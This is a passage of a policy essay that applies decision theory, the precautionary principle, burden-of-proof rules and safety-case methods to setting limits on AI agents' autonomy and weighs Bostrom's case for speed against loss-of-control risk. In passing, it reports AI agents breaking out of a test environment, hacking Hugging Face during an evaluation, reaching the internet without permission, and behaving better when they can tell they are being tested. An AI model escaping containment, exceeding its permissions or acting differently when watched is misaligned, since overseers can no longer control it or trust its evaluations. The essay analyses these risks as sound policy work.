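Delays produce a similar split. Liski and Salanié show that a larger legacy justifies going further if the damage would be much the same whatever people did after triggering the catastrophe. They call this fatalism, since one may as well enjoy the benefits first if disaster is probably coming anyway. But if retreating would greatly reduce the damage, a larger legacy justifies pulling back for a while, then advancing again as years pass without a catastrophe. For AI, the right response depends on whether people could still limit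 the harm by withdrawing models and permissions. They could if the danger came from agents running inside companies, but probably not if copies were already spreading beyond anyone's reach.

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulates climate policy when the policymaker learns about a tipping point by watching how the system responds in each period. The possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C, which requires substantially tighter policy but far less than a ban on emissions. The number itself does not carry over to AI, since it depends on climate damage and the alternatives to burning fuel.

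Diekert's model also weakens the popular case for proceeding in small steps. If crossing the threshold causes immediate harm, the harm is the same however far one oversteps, and there is no warning, then ten small steps carry the same total risk as one large step over the same distance. In that case, the best plan is to take a single step or none. Small steps help when a larger overshoot does more damage, or when there are warnings that people will act on. A developer that promises to go gradually should therefore be able to say what warning it expects and how it would respond.

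More uncertainty can also call for a higher limit. Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, found that reducing uncertainty can first increase the best level of precaution and then decrease it. The invented example behaves the same way if the stakes are only 10 and developers apply the survival rule, stopping when the risk of the next small step reaches *b*/*C*. The limit is about 79 hours with a spread of one doubling, 34 hours with three, and about 260 hours with eight. When people have almost no idea where the threshold is, each step along the scale adds little risk, so holding back adds little safety. With stakes of 1,000, this reversal would require a spread of hundreds of doublings, so someone who thinks the stakes are high can't use it to justify a higher limit.

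### What a limit set too low would cost

A low limit could have a great many victims, but they are hard to identify because nobody knows which patients a missing treatment would have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case for counting them. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that AI far beyond human ability might cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

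Bostrom first compares launching such an AI immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If it worked, and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With a chance *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

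The 97 per cent is arithmetically correct, but it comes from comparing two options that few regulators face, because a limit can be temporary. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually a few years or less, though it is longer if the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. The case for an early launch is stronger when safety progress is either very fast, since the danger soon passes, or very slow, since waiting achieves little.

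Suppose launching carries a 20 per cent risk, and a year of research would cut it by a tenth, to 18 per cent. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year, and a launch would have had an 80 per cent chance of saving them. These deaths mean that waiting a year lowers the average chance of being saved by two percentage points, which exactly offsets the two-point gain from the research.

But an annual death rate of one in 40 is much too high for the near future. It would mean about 205 million deaths a year, while the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly one person in 130. The model gets its figure from a 40-year life expectancy by spreading the risk of death evenly over time, but most people die late in life. At the real death rate, waiting the year would lose about 0.6 points and save two. For delays of a few years, Bostrom's model overstates the loss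 from waiting by a factor of about three.

The same death toll gives a rough value for the stakes. Suppose that AI will eventually end all deaths, which is generous to the case for speed, and that setting the limit one doubling lower delays this by 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling time. About 18.6 million people would die during that delay. If everyone alive died, that would be about 8.2 billion deaths, or 440 times as many. Stakes of 440, with the bell curve and a spread of two doublings, put the limit at about four hours. So the limit stays low even when every death in the world during the delay is counted against it, provided the limit only delays the end of deaths and doesn't prevent it.

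Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. Including future generations would lower the limit further. If doing so made extinction a thousand times worse, the limit would fall to about 21 minutes.

Growth is the other large benefit. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, which Bostrom summarises, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. For people who are already comfortable, becoming ten times richer may be worth very little risk of death. If AI also lengthens lives, the planner accepts much more total risk, because extra years can still be valuable to people who gain little from consuming more. Losing medical advances is therefore a stronger argument against a low limit than losing wealth. *A simple model of AGI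 deployment risk*, an undated forum essay, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers should accept more.

Delay harms some people more than others. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and healthy are better able to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the wait.

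Bostrom's preferred strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would build the system quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers could learn most about its safety once they had the system itself to study. This would put the safety margin between building and release, with little or no margin on ability. The strategy works only if a finished system is safe to keep in a laboratory. Bostrom's model places all the risk of AI catastrophe at launch, but the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, which is evidence against assuming that systems are safe before release.

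A badly designed pause could also raise the risk it was meant to reduce. Bostrom suggests, for example, that work might move to less careful developers or into secret military projects, or that hardware might keep improving during the pause and AI capabilities might jump when it ended. An early pause that appeared pointless could also make people less willing to accept a later one that mattered. The calculation should include these effects, but they depend on how governments write and enforce the rule, so they count against particular pauses more than against low limits in general.

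Critics object to the whole approach. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader complained that it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, yet people will quote it as support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may be one component of a more plausible view, and did not defend them as the whole of it. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means the 97 per cent figure should not be quoted as an acceptable level of risk.

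### What would justify a permissive limit

The same calculation can produce a high limit. The table below uses the survival rule, which also works when the stakes are small.

| Stakes (*C*/*b*) | Belief about the threshold | Best limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% chance that none exists; otherwise median 256 hours, spread 2 | 8.6 hours |
| 10 | Median 256 hours, spread 2 | 44 hours |
| 2.5 | Median 256 hours, spread 2 | 256 hours |
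| 1,000 | Median 11,000 hours, spread 1 | 1,000 hours |
| 1,000 | Median 91,000 hours, spread 2 | 1,000 hours |

Being 90 per cent sure that no threshold exists has the same effect on the limit as cutting the stakes tenfold. With stakes of 1,000, that still leaves the limit well below the level of today's models. Someone who wants a limit of 1,000 hours at those stakes has to place the threshold at around five and a half working years if they are fairly sure of its position, and at around 45 working years if they are not.

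Low stakes affect the limit more, and they are plausible if the worst likely outcome is damage that people can contain, or if each step of autonomy brings very large benefits. But only the benefits of more autonomy count here, and some of the medicine Bostrom hopes for might come from specialised systems that need little autonomy. Bostrom accepts that such systems might produce an anti-ageing breakthrough, and that this could make a much longer wait for superintelligence worthwhile.

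The stakes fall furthest if the limit is permanent. Suppose gaining Bostrom's extra 1,360 years of life would take ten more doublings, each contributing equally. Each doubling would then be worth 136 years per person, against the 40 that a catastrophe would take away, so the stakes would be about 0.3 and the best limit would be far above the median estimate of the threshold. With a temporary limit, the same hopes for medicine gave stakes of 440. Bostrom's argument against a low limit is therefore strongest if the limit can never rise, which gives people who support a low limit a strong reason to specify how it could.

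## What should decide when the probabilities cannot be trusted?

The limits in the previous section depended most on the probabilities least supported by evidence. Giving the curve heavier tails cut one limit from 2.8 hours to 6.5 minutes, and no experiment can determine which curve is right.

Economists separate risk, where people can put probabilities on the possible outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not say how likely each is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) suggests that AI catastrophe may be a case of uncertainty. He uses the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be coaxed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number.

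Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that probability forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot be trusted. A car insurer can base a probability on records of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate one from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither records nor an exact model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The same objection applies to the invented curves used so far.

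One old method is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 1 and 1,024 hours. The chance that it is below 32 hours is 3 per cent if every hour is equally likely, but 50 per cent if every doubling is equally likely. Someone who knows nothing more about the threshold has no reason to prefer hours to doublings, so Sunstein is right to call the method arbitrary.

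### Three policies and three possible worlds

Suppose a regulator can hold the limit at today's level of autonomy, allow one more step, or set no limit. The threshold may be near (the next step would cross it), far (one step is safe, but developers with no limit would eventually cross it) or absent. The payoffs are invented, and −1,000 represents loss of control.

| Policy | Threshold near | Threshold far | No threshold |
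|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One step | −1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| No limit | −1,000 | −1,000 | 50 |

Sometimes a rough idea of the probabilities is enough. Taking one step is better than holding only if there is less than about a 1 per cent chance (10 ÷ 1,020) that the threshold is near. If every serious estimate were between 2 and 20 per cent, the regulator could decide to hold without knowing which was right. Sunstein recommends this kind of breakeven analysis when people can at least agree on a range.

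For AI, the plausible range of probabilities probably includes the breakeven point, and two defensible curves lead to opposite decisions. The earlier curve with a median of 400 hours gives about a 6 per cent chance that the threshold lies between 27 and 54 hours, the next doubling for the best public models. A curve with a median of 2,000 hours and a spread of 1.2 instead of 1.8 gives about 0.1 per cent.

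Under maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 10 for holding and −1,000 for either alternative, so the regulator holds.

Minimax regret also needs no probabilities, but it accounts for missed benefits. An option's regret in a given world is how much worse it does than the best option for that world. The regulator picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

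| Policy | Regret if near | Regret if far | Regret if absent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| One step | 1,010 | 0 | 30 | 1,010 |
| No limit | 1,010 | 1,020 | 0 | 1,020 |

The regulator again chooses to hold. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the payoffs make the decision easy. The loss from holding never exceeds 40, while the other policies can lead to losses of over 1,000.

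Maximin and minimax regret give different answers when the missed benefits are large. Suppose that having no limit would be worth 5,000 if there were no threshold, perhaps because AI would then end ageing. Holding would then have a possible regret of 4,990, while the largest regret from having no limit would still be 1,020, so minimax regret would switch to no limit. Maximin would still lead to holding, even if the benefit were five million.

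Scholars disagree about which decision rule counts as precautionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to the animals that drink there. The lake might also recover by itself, or die regardless. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17, compared with −12 for leaving the lake alone, so maximin favors leaving it alone. The largest regret is 7 for leaving it alone and 5 for adding the chemical, so minimax regret favors adding it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution is about avoiding the worst outcome. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. A regulator who applies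 maximin to AI has in effect decided that no number of missed cures could justify the risk.

### If a rival crosses anyway

The first table assumes that holding works. But if a less careful rival will take the next step whatever the regulator does, and the threshold is near, holding ends in disaster too. A later section discusses how likely a rival is to do this.

| Policy | Near | Far | Absent | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
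|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | −1,000 | 10 | 10 | −1,000 | 40 |
| One step | −1,000 | 20 | 20 | −1,000 | 30 |
| No limit | −1,000 | −1,000 | 50 | −1,000 | 1,020 |

Maximin now gives a three-way tie, so it offers no guidance. Minimax regret favours one step, which is hard to dispute on these numbers because one step does at least as well as holding in every world and better in two.

But the result depends on the rival being certain to cross. If the rival might stop, the near world splits into two cases. In one, the rival crosses and the regulator's choice makes no difference. In the other, the rival stops, so holding yields 10 while taking one step causes a disaster valued at −1,000. The regret for taking the step is again 1,010, so holding is once more the minimax-regret choice. The policies remain tied under maximin, because each could still end in −1,000.

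Minimax regret goes back to favouring holding too easily, because even the faintest chance that the rival stops is enough. Probabilities, if anyone had them, would give a more sensible answer. With a 6 per cent chance that the threshold is near, holding is the better choice if there is at least a 16 per cent chance that the rival would stop as well. "Somebody else will do it anyway" is therefore a good argument for taking the step only when one is quite sure that somebody else will.

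### When the worst case is a reasonable guide

Maximin is unworkable as a general rule because a person who followed it strictly would never cross a road to collect a prize. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: reliable probabilities are unavailable, people care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the feared outcomes are realistic. In an example of Gardiner's that Sunstein quotes, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second.

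AI autonomy comes close to being a case where the probabilities cannot be trusted, because the limit set on it depends on the low end of the range of possible thresholds, where there is almost no evidence.

The claim that the feared outcome is realistic was more open to dispute in 2025 than it is now. That year, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research might show that it is. They expected a system that took commands too literally to fail at a minor task and be redesigned long before anyone trusted it with an important one. Since then, agents have broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. This makes a catastrophe hard to dismiss as fantasy, though it does not show that one is likely. Being realistic is a low standard in any case, because an improbable threat can meet it.

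A loss of control that causes human extinction easily meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. A bounded loss of control that costs a few billion dollars probably does not, since countries accept the risk of floods and industrial accidents on that scale.

The argument for maximin is weakest on the remaining condition, the one about gains, because a patient with a fatal disease does not regard a cure as a small gain above an acceptable minimum. The condition is easier to meet if the hold is short, or if specialised systems with little autonomy could supply most of the medicine. It plainly fails for a permanent limit that gives up large medical benefits.

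Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* lists the conditions for using maximin and includes a requirement that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. A limit does not meet that requirement if rivals are outside it. Steel mainly objects that the conditions pick out cases so easy that many decision rules agree about them, as they did in the first table. The conditions give little help with harder cases, such as one where holding requires giving up a lot or might not work. So maximin can justify a temporary hold on general agents at the frontier if most developers take part, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

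Some philosophers would give the worst case extra weight even if the probabilities were known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends precaution on the ground that people may reasonably care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about average results. On that view, better forecasts would not remove the case for a safety margin. It also allows giving more weight to the worst case while still considering other outcomes, unlike maximin, which ignores how large the possible gains are.

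### A cap on the chance of catastrophe

A regulator might instead set a maximum tolerable chance of catastrophe, rule out every option above it, and choose freely among the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a strict version by the philosopher Martin Peterson, which rules out any option with a chance above zero of a bad enough outcome. For AI that would probably rule out everything, including holding, so a usable cap has to be above zero. One precedent is the American ban on adding carcinogens to food, which regulators read as applying to risks greater than one in a million (Sunstein 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*).

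A cap is practical because people can debate it in public without having to agree on how valuable a cure is or how bad extinction would be. But it still requires a probability, and a stricter cap depends more on the part of the curve that nobody can check. The table applies three caps to the bell curve and the heavy-tailed curve from the previous section.

| Highest tolerable chance that the limit is above the threshold | Limit with the bell curve | Limit with the heavy-tailed curve |
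|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 hours | 35 hours |
| 1% | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 0.1% | 3.5 hours | 3.5 seconds |

With a 10 per cent cap, the choice of curve hardly matters, but few people would accept a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that might kill everyone. With a cap of one in a thousand, agents may work on tasks that take half a morning under one curve and on nothing at all under another. A regulator who announces a very strict cap therefore still relies on unreliable probabilities, and may have made the problem worse by hiding it behind an exact number.

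The cap also has to apply to the total risk over the whole course of development. A rule that allowed a 1 per cent risk for each doubling of autonomy would allow a total risk of nearly 10 per cent over ten doublings.

### Three strengths of precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to guide decisions without reliable probabilities. It appears in many environmental agreements and in a recital of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its dozens of versions differ mainly in how bad the threat must be, how much evidence is needed to act, and what action people should take.

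The weak form of the precautionary principle, as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty to put off "cost-effective measures" where damage might be serious or irreversible. Even Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, accepts this. It justifies setting a limit before anyone has proved where the danger lies, but it does not help decide how low the limit should be.

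The strong form of the precautionary principle calls for action against any possible threat to health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, partly adopts this form. It drops the requirement that damage be serious or irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, the strong form would stop any increase in autonomy that might conceivably lead to harm.

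The catastrophe-only form is just as strict but applies only to the worst threats. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, for example, defines a catastrophe as an outcome in which millions of people could suffer severely. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, explains how to keep such a rule from applying to every frightening story. A threat first has to meet a minimum standard of plausibility, however terrible it would be. If it passes, the greater the harm, the less further evidence is needed to justify precautions. The fear that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health fails at the first stage, so the number of people who use phones is irrelevant.

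Hopster would use cost-benefit analysis where the probabilities are reasonably clear, and precaution where they are obscure but the harm is a real possibility. This division is sensible for AI too. A company deciding whether an agent may issue refunds can estimate the losses from past errors, but it has no such record for an agent that can do a month of unsupervised research.

### Does precaution forbid itself?

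Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids them all. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from bad medicines, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. When American officials considered stricter limits on arsenic in drinking water, one worry was that the cost would close local water systems and push people towards private wells with far more arsenic.

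The same problem arises with a limit on AI, which could delay treatments, deprive software defenders of better tools, and let less careful developers take the lead. A rule that forbids the next step because of a speculative risk would also forbid the limit because of these risks. Sunstein thinks people miss this contradiction because they notice what they might lose to a new technology and overlook the harm they already suffer without it.

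Steel accepts that this defeats a principle that treats every plausible harm alike, and adds two requirements in response. Consistency means that the same version of the principle must not condemn the precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes that test. In practice, regulators would first name the harm they want to prevent, then use the lowest standard of evidence that does not also rule out their own remedy.

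With AI, the precautionary principle's result depends heavily on how the regulator defines the harm. If the harm is "millions of people suffer severely", a long delay to a cure for cancer could qualify, and the principle would then rule out both holding and advancing, as Sunstein predicts. If the harm is a permanent loss of human control, slower medical progress does not qualify and the contradiction disappears. It returns if holding would let a careless rival cross the threshold. The regulator would then have to require stronger evidence of danger before acting, or find a precaution that also covers the rival.

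Efficiency matters more than it may seem. If withholding an agent's access to money, passwords and the open internet gave as much protection as limiting its ability, the regulator should withhold access and not limit ability. But it may not give as much protection, since agents have already reached the internet without permission.

A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes the book for leaving words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" vague. It also raises the concern that the same danger could be counted several times if cautious scientists report to cautious regulators who then apply a cautious rule. This could easily happen in AI policy. An evaluator might round up a model's ability, a forecaster might assume a low threshold, and a regulator might then apply maximin to the result. Each step is reasonable alone,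 but nobody would know how large the combined safety margin was.

### Mistakes that people can correct

If people would die whether the limit is set too low or too high, precaution is justified only if there is some reason to fear one error more than the other. The best candidate is that people can later raise a limit that was too low, but after a permanent loss of control they can no longer lower one that was too high.

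The payoff table can show what this is worth. Suppose the chance that the threshold is near is 0.5 per cent. One step then has an average payoff of 14.9, which beats the 10 from holding for ever. If a year's hold would reveal whether the threshold was near, the regulator could then take the step only if it was safe, for an average of 19.95 minus the payoff lost through the delay. Waiting is the best choice if that loss is less than about 5. Economists call this gain option value, and it does not require any special fear of disaster. It does depend on people learning something during the wait, because otherwise the delay only lowers the payoff.

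A limit set too low also does permanent harm, because people will die during the delay. But after a year of unnecessary caution, the regulator can still raise the limit for the people who are left, which would be impossible after human extinction.

The most direct opponent of precaution is the futurist Max More, who proposed a rival rule in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). He treats the freedom to innovate as valuable in itself and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. Under his rule, regulators should count lost opportunities as fully as direct harm and keep their measures in proportion to the size and probability of the danger. Econlib (2007) develops the economic argument that people can see what drastic change has brought by comparing life today with life a thousand years ago, but cannot see the progress that a ban prevents.

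Steel looked at supposed examples of excessive caution and found that many involved no regulation, or something as mild as a warning label on saccharin, while slow responses to dangers such as asbestos did great and lasting damage. This comparison is useful evidence about the regulations that people complain about. But it cannot include the medicines that nobody developed because the rules made them too expensive to try, which is a serious objection to the historical case for precaution.

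Even so, More's own principle can partly support a limit on AI. According to Econlib, its rules for ranking threats include putting irreversible or persistent effects ahead of temporary ones, and more certain threats ahead of less certain ones. A permanent loss of control ranks near the top under the first rule and near the bottom under the second. The principle does not settle which rule should take priority, so people who disagree about AI can both cite it.

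### Resilience instead of a limit

When probabilities are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for policies that help regardless of whose view of the risk turns out to be right. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Much of this consists of what they call "no regret" policies: early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and better defences for vulnerable systems. These are worth having whether the danger threshold is near, far or absent.

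They think restriction fails the same test, because it limits people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, and concentrates the technology in a few companies, so that one flaw or one stolen model can affect everybody. Restriction may also not last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that controls on nuclear weapons could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known. Openly available models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. If restriction delays the spread of capabilities by only those months, they argue, governments should use the time to prepare for it.

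Kapoor and Narayanan offer software security as evidence. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Governments once tried to restrict strong encryption, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping. These precedents are encouraging, though Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of internet worms were painful.

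The May essay is about misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do harm, and its lessons apply only partly to loss of control. Better-protected hospitals and power grids would help against a runaway agent as they would against a criminal. But recovery depends on people still being in charge, so resilience is a good response to a bounded loss of control but hardly helps if the loss is permanent.

Resilience can still justify a somewhat higher limit. If it cut the loss in the payoff table from 1,000 to 200, one more step would be worth taking at up to a 4.5 per cent chance that the threshold was near, instead of 1 per cent. Maximin and minimax regret would still favour holding. The strongest permissive case therefore needs both good defences and some confidence that the worst outcomes are very unlikely or that people could recover from them. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that kind of judgement when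 it supports restriction.

Most of their programme is compatible with a limit, and a government could start on it now without settling these questions. The conflict is over measures such as promoting open models, which they recommend pursuing cautiously while admitting that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change policy if AI develops differently from what they expect. That is a reasonable safeguard for most policies, but not for releasing open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

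## Who has to prove that more autonomy is safe?

Max More puts the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence, on people who want to restrict a technology, while the Wingspread Statement puts it on people who want to introduce one. It hardly matters who carries the burden when the evidence is strong, but if the evidence is too weak, whoever carries it loses the decision.

The earlier curve for the danger threshold shows how large the effect can be. It had a median of 400 hours, a very wide spread, and a 10 per cent chance that no threshold exists. Suppose everybody accepts that curve and disagrees only about the rule of proof.

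| Rule | Longest time horizon allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers must be 99% sure that a system is below the threshold | 6.5 hours |
| Developers must be 95% sure that it is below | 23 hours |
| Whichever side is more likely to be right wins | 510 hours |
| The regulator must be 75% sure that it is above | 2,300 hours |
| The regulator must be 95% sure that it is above | No limit |

Everyone in this example agrees on the facts. The last rule never stops anything, because the curve gives only a 90 per cent chance that a threshold exists. Legislators who choose one of these rules are setting the limit, even if they never mention a number of hours.

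### Who, how much, and what happens meanwhile

A rule of proof sets who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens by default until there is enough. The default is easy to overlook, but the history of American drug law shows how much it matters.

Under a 1938 law, manufacturers had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 the FDA gave the application for thalidomide, a sedative, to Frances Kelsey. Kelsey had no evidence that it harmed unborn children, but kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. Congress changed the default in 1962, so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA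 approves it. Manufacturers had to supply evidence under both laws, but after the change they could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had not objected in time.

American law reverses the burden of proof for dietary supplements. Companies can sell most of them without approval, and the FDA has to show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market. The agency proposed restrictions on ephedra, a herbal stimulant, in 1997 but didn't ban it until 2004, after receiving reports of more than 100 deaths.

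Each approach accepts one kind of error to avoid another. Suppose developers propose 100 AI systems, of which 90 are safe and 10 are dangerous, and the evidence is conclusive for half of each group. If developers must prove a system is safe before releasing it, 45 safe systems are withheld and no dangerous ones are released. If they can release any system until somebody shows that it is harmful, all 90 safe systems are released, along with five dangerous ones. Wrongly treating a safe system as dangerous is a false positive, and wrongly treating a dangerous system as safe is a false negative.

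Requiring approval therefore results in 45 false positives instead of five false negatives. That is better if releasing a dangerous system is more than nine times as bad as withholding a safe one. If only one system in a thousand were dangerous, releasing it would have to be about a thousand times as bad. An approval rule is easy to defend for systems that might cause a permanent loss of control, but much harder for every chatbot.

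### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence we need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

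If wrongly accepting that a system is safe is *k* times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the confidence required is *k* / (*k* + 1), by the same reasoning as the shopkeepers' rule for ordering newspapers. When *k* is 999, that is 99.9 per cent. The value of *k* is likely to be much higher for letting an agent train its successor than for letting it book meetings, so a company that requires equally strong evidence for both has probably set at least one of the standards wrongly.

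Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Under this attractive division of labour, AI evaluators would supply the numbers and elected officials would decide what risk to take. But Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that scientists make judgements about what risk to take long before anyone calculates a probability. Between 1978 and 1990, three groups of pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats fed dioxin and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist has a reason to classify a borderline slide as cancer if they most fear missing a poison, and a reason not to if they most fear needless regulation.

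AI evaluators also have to interpret ambiguous evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate research, which relied partly on a survey of how people used the models. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the sample was too small for the survey to be much evidence about the overall risk either way.

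### What testing alone can prove

The most obvious way to prove that a system is safe is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose that it fails on a share *p* of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so statisticians use the value of *p* that makes it exactly 5 per cent as an upper bound. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

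*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 runs without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, or 4.7 million with one failure. For the same reason, drugs with excellent trial results sometimes turn out to be harmful. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the trial still cannot rule out that it affects one patient in 2,000.

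Three million runs are easier to complete with software than with aircraft. If each took an hour, 6,000 copies of an agent could finish in three weeks. Making the runs representative of real use is harder. Three million attempts at the same 300 tasks mostly provide evidence about those tasks, and copies of one model share its flaws, so their failures are not independent. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, and most of the models in the study by Huang and colleagues could tell. Finally, no responsible evaluator would run a trial in which failure meant actually losing control.

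A failure rate of one in a million may not be low enough, because an agent run a billion times a year would fail a thousand times. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) offers, as an illustration, a stricter target of less than a one in 10 million chance per year that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To show this from operating records alone, developers would need 30 million years of operation without such an event, added up over all comparable systems.

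### Arguments instead of counts

Before a nuclear power station opens, its operator writes a safety case, which must explain why the plant is safe as well as report how it performed in tests. British nuclear regulators introduced the practice in 1965, and it spread to other industries after a series of accidents cast doubt on the older method of following fixed design rules.

A safety case has to include an argument that the system is safe, the evidence for it, a statement of what counts as safe enough, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl and colleagues explain that reviewers assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the developer argues that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The sketch includes a safety margin for a year of better prompting and tools, and for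 some further training. Once improvements exceed this margin, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

Such a case can need far less testing than counting does, because a model that cannot do something in easy conditions will probably not do it in hard ones. But a developer has to show that its model is below its own thresholds and also explain why models below those thresholds are safe. For loss of control, nobody can yet explain this well, for the reasons Stix and colleagues gave about the present state of the science.

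Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long experience with systems such as aircraft flight controls. They report that no accident in a modern aircraft has resulted from engineers failing to verify that the software met its specification. The accidents came from mistakes about what the specification should require. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Developers could likewise rigorously prove the claims in an AI safety case and still leave out a serious hazard.

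Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against defining the system too narrowly. American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own, because the danger of software depends on what it controls. By that reasoning, a safety case for an agent should cover its permissions, its users and the company running it. The AI safety policies they had examined by late 2024 relied on weak methods, such as having people try to provoke bad behaviour and then retraining the model. They compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", and would add a separate guard that blocks unsafe actions and is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. Their advice is more useful for limits on what agents may do than for limits on what developers may train, since a guard can block a bank transfer but can't make a model less capable.

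Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think much of the AI work has borrowed the name "safety case" without the practice. Aerospace engineers argue that an engine is safe by pointing to decisions throughout its design that made failure less likely, as well as to the tests it survived. AI developers usually write their cases after training, when the main argument they can make is that they looked for problems and found none. Feakins and colleagues fear this will lead to "paper safety", documents that approve decisions people have already made.

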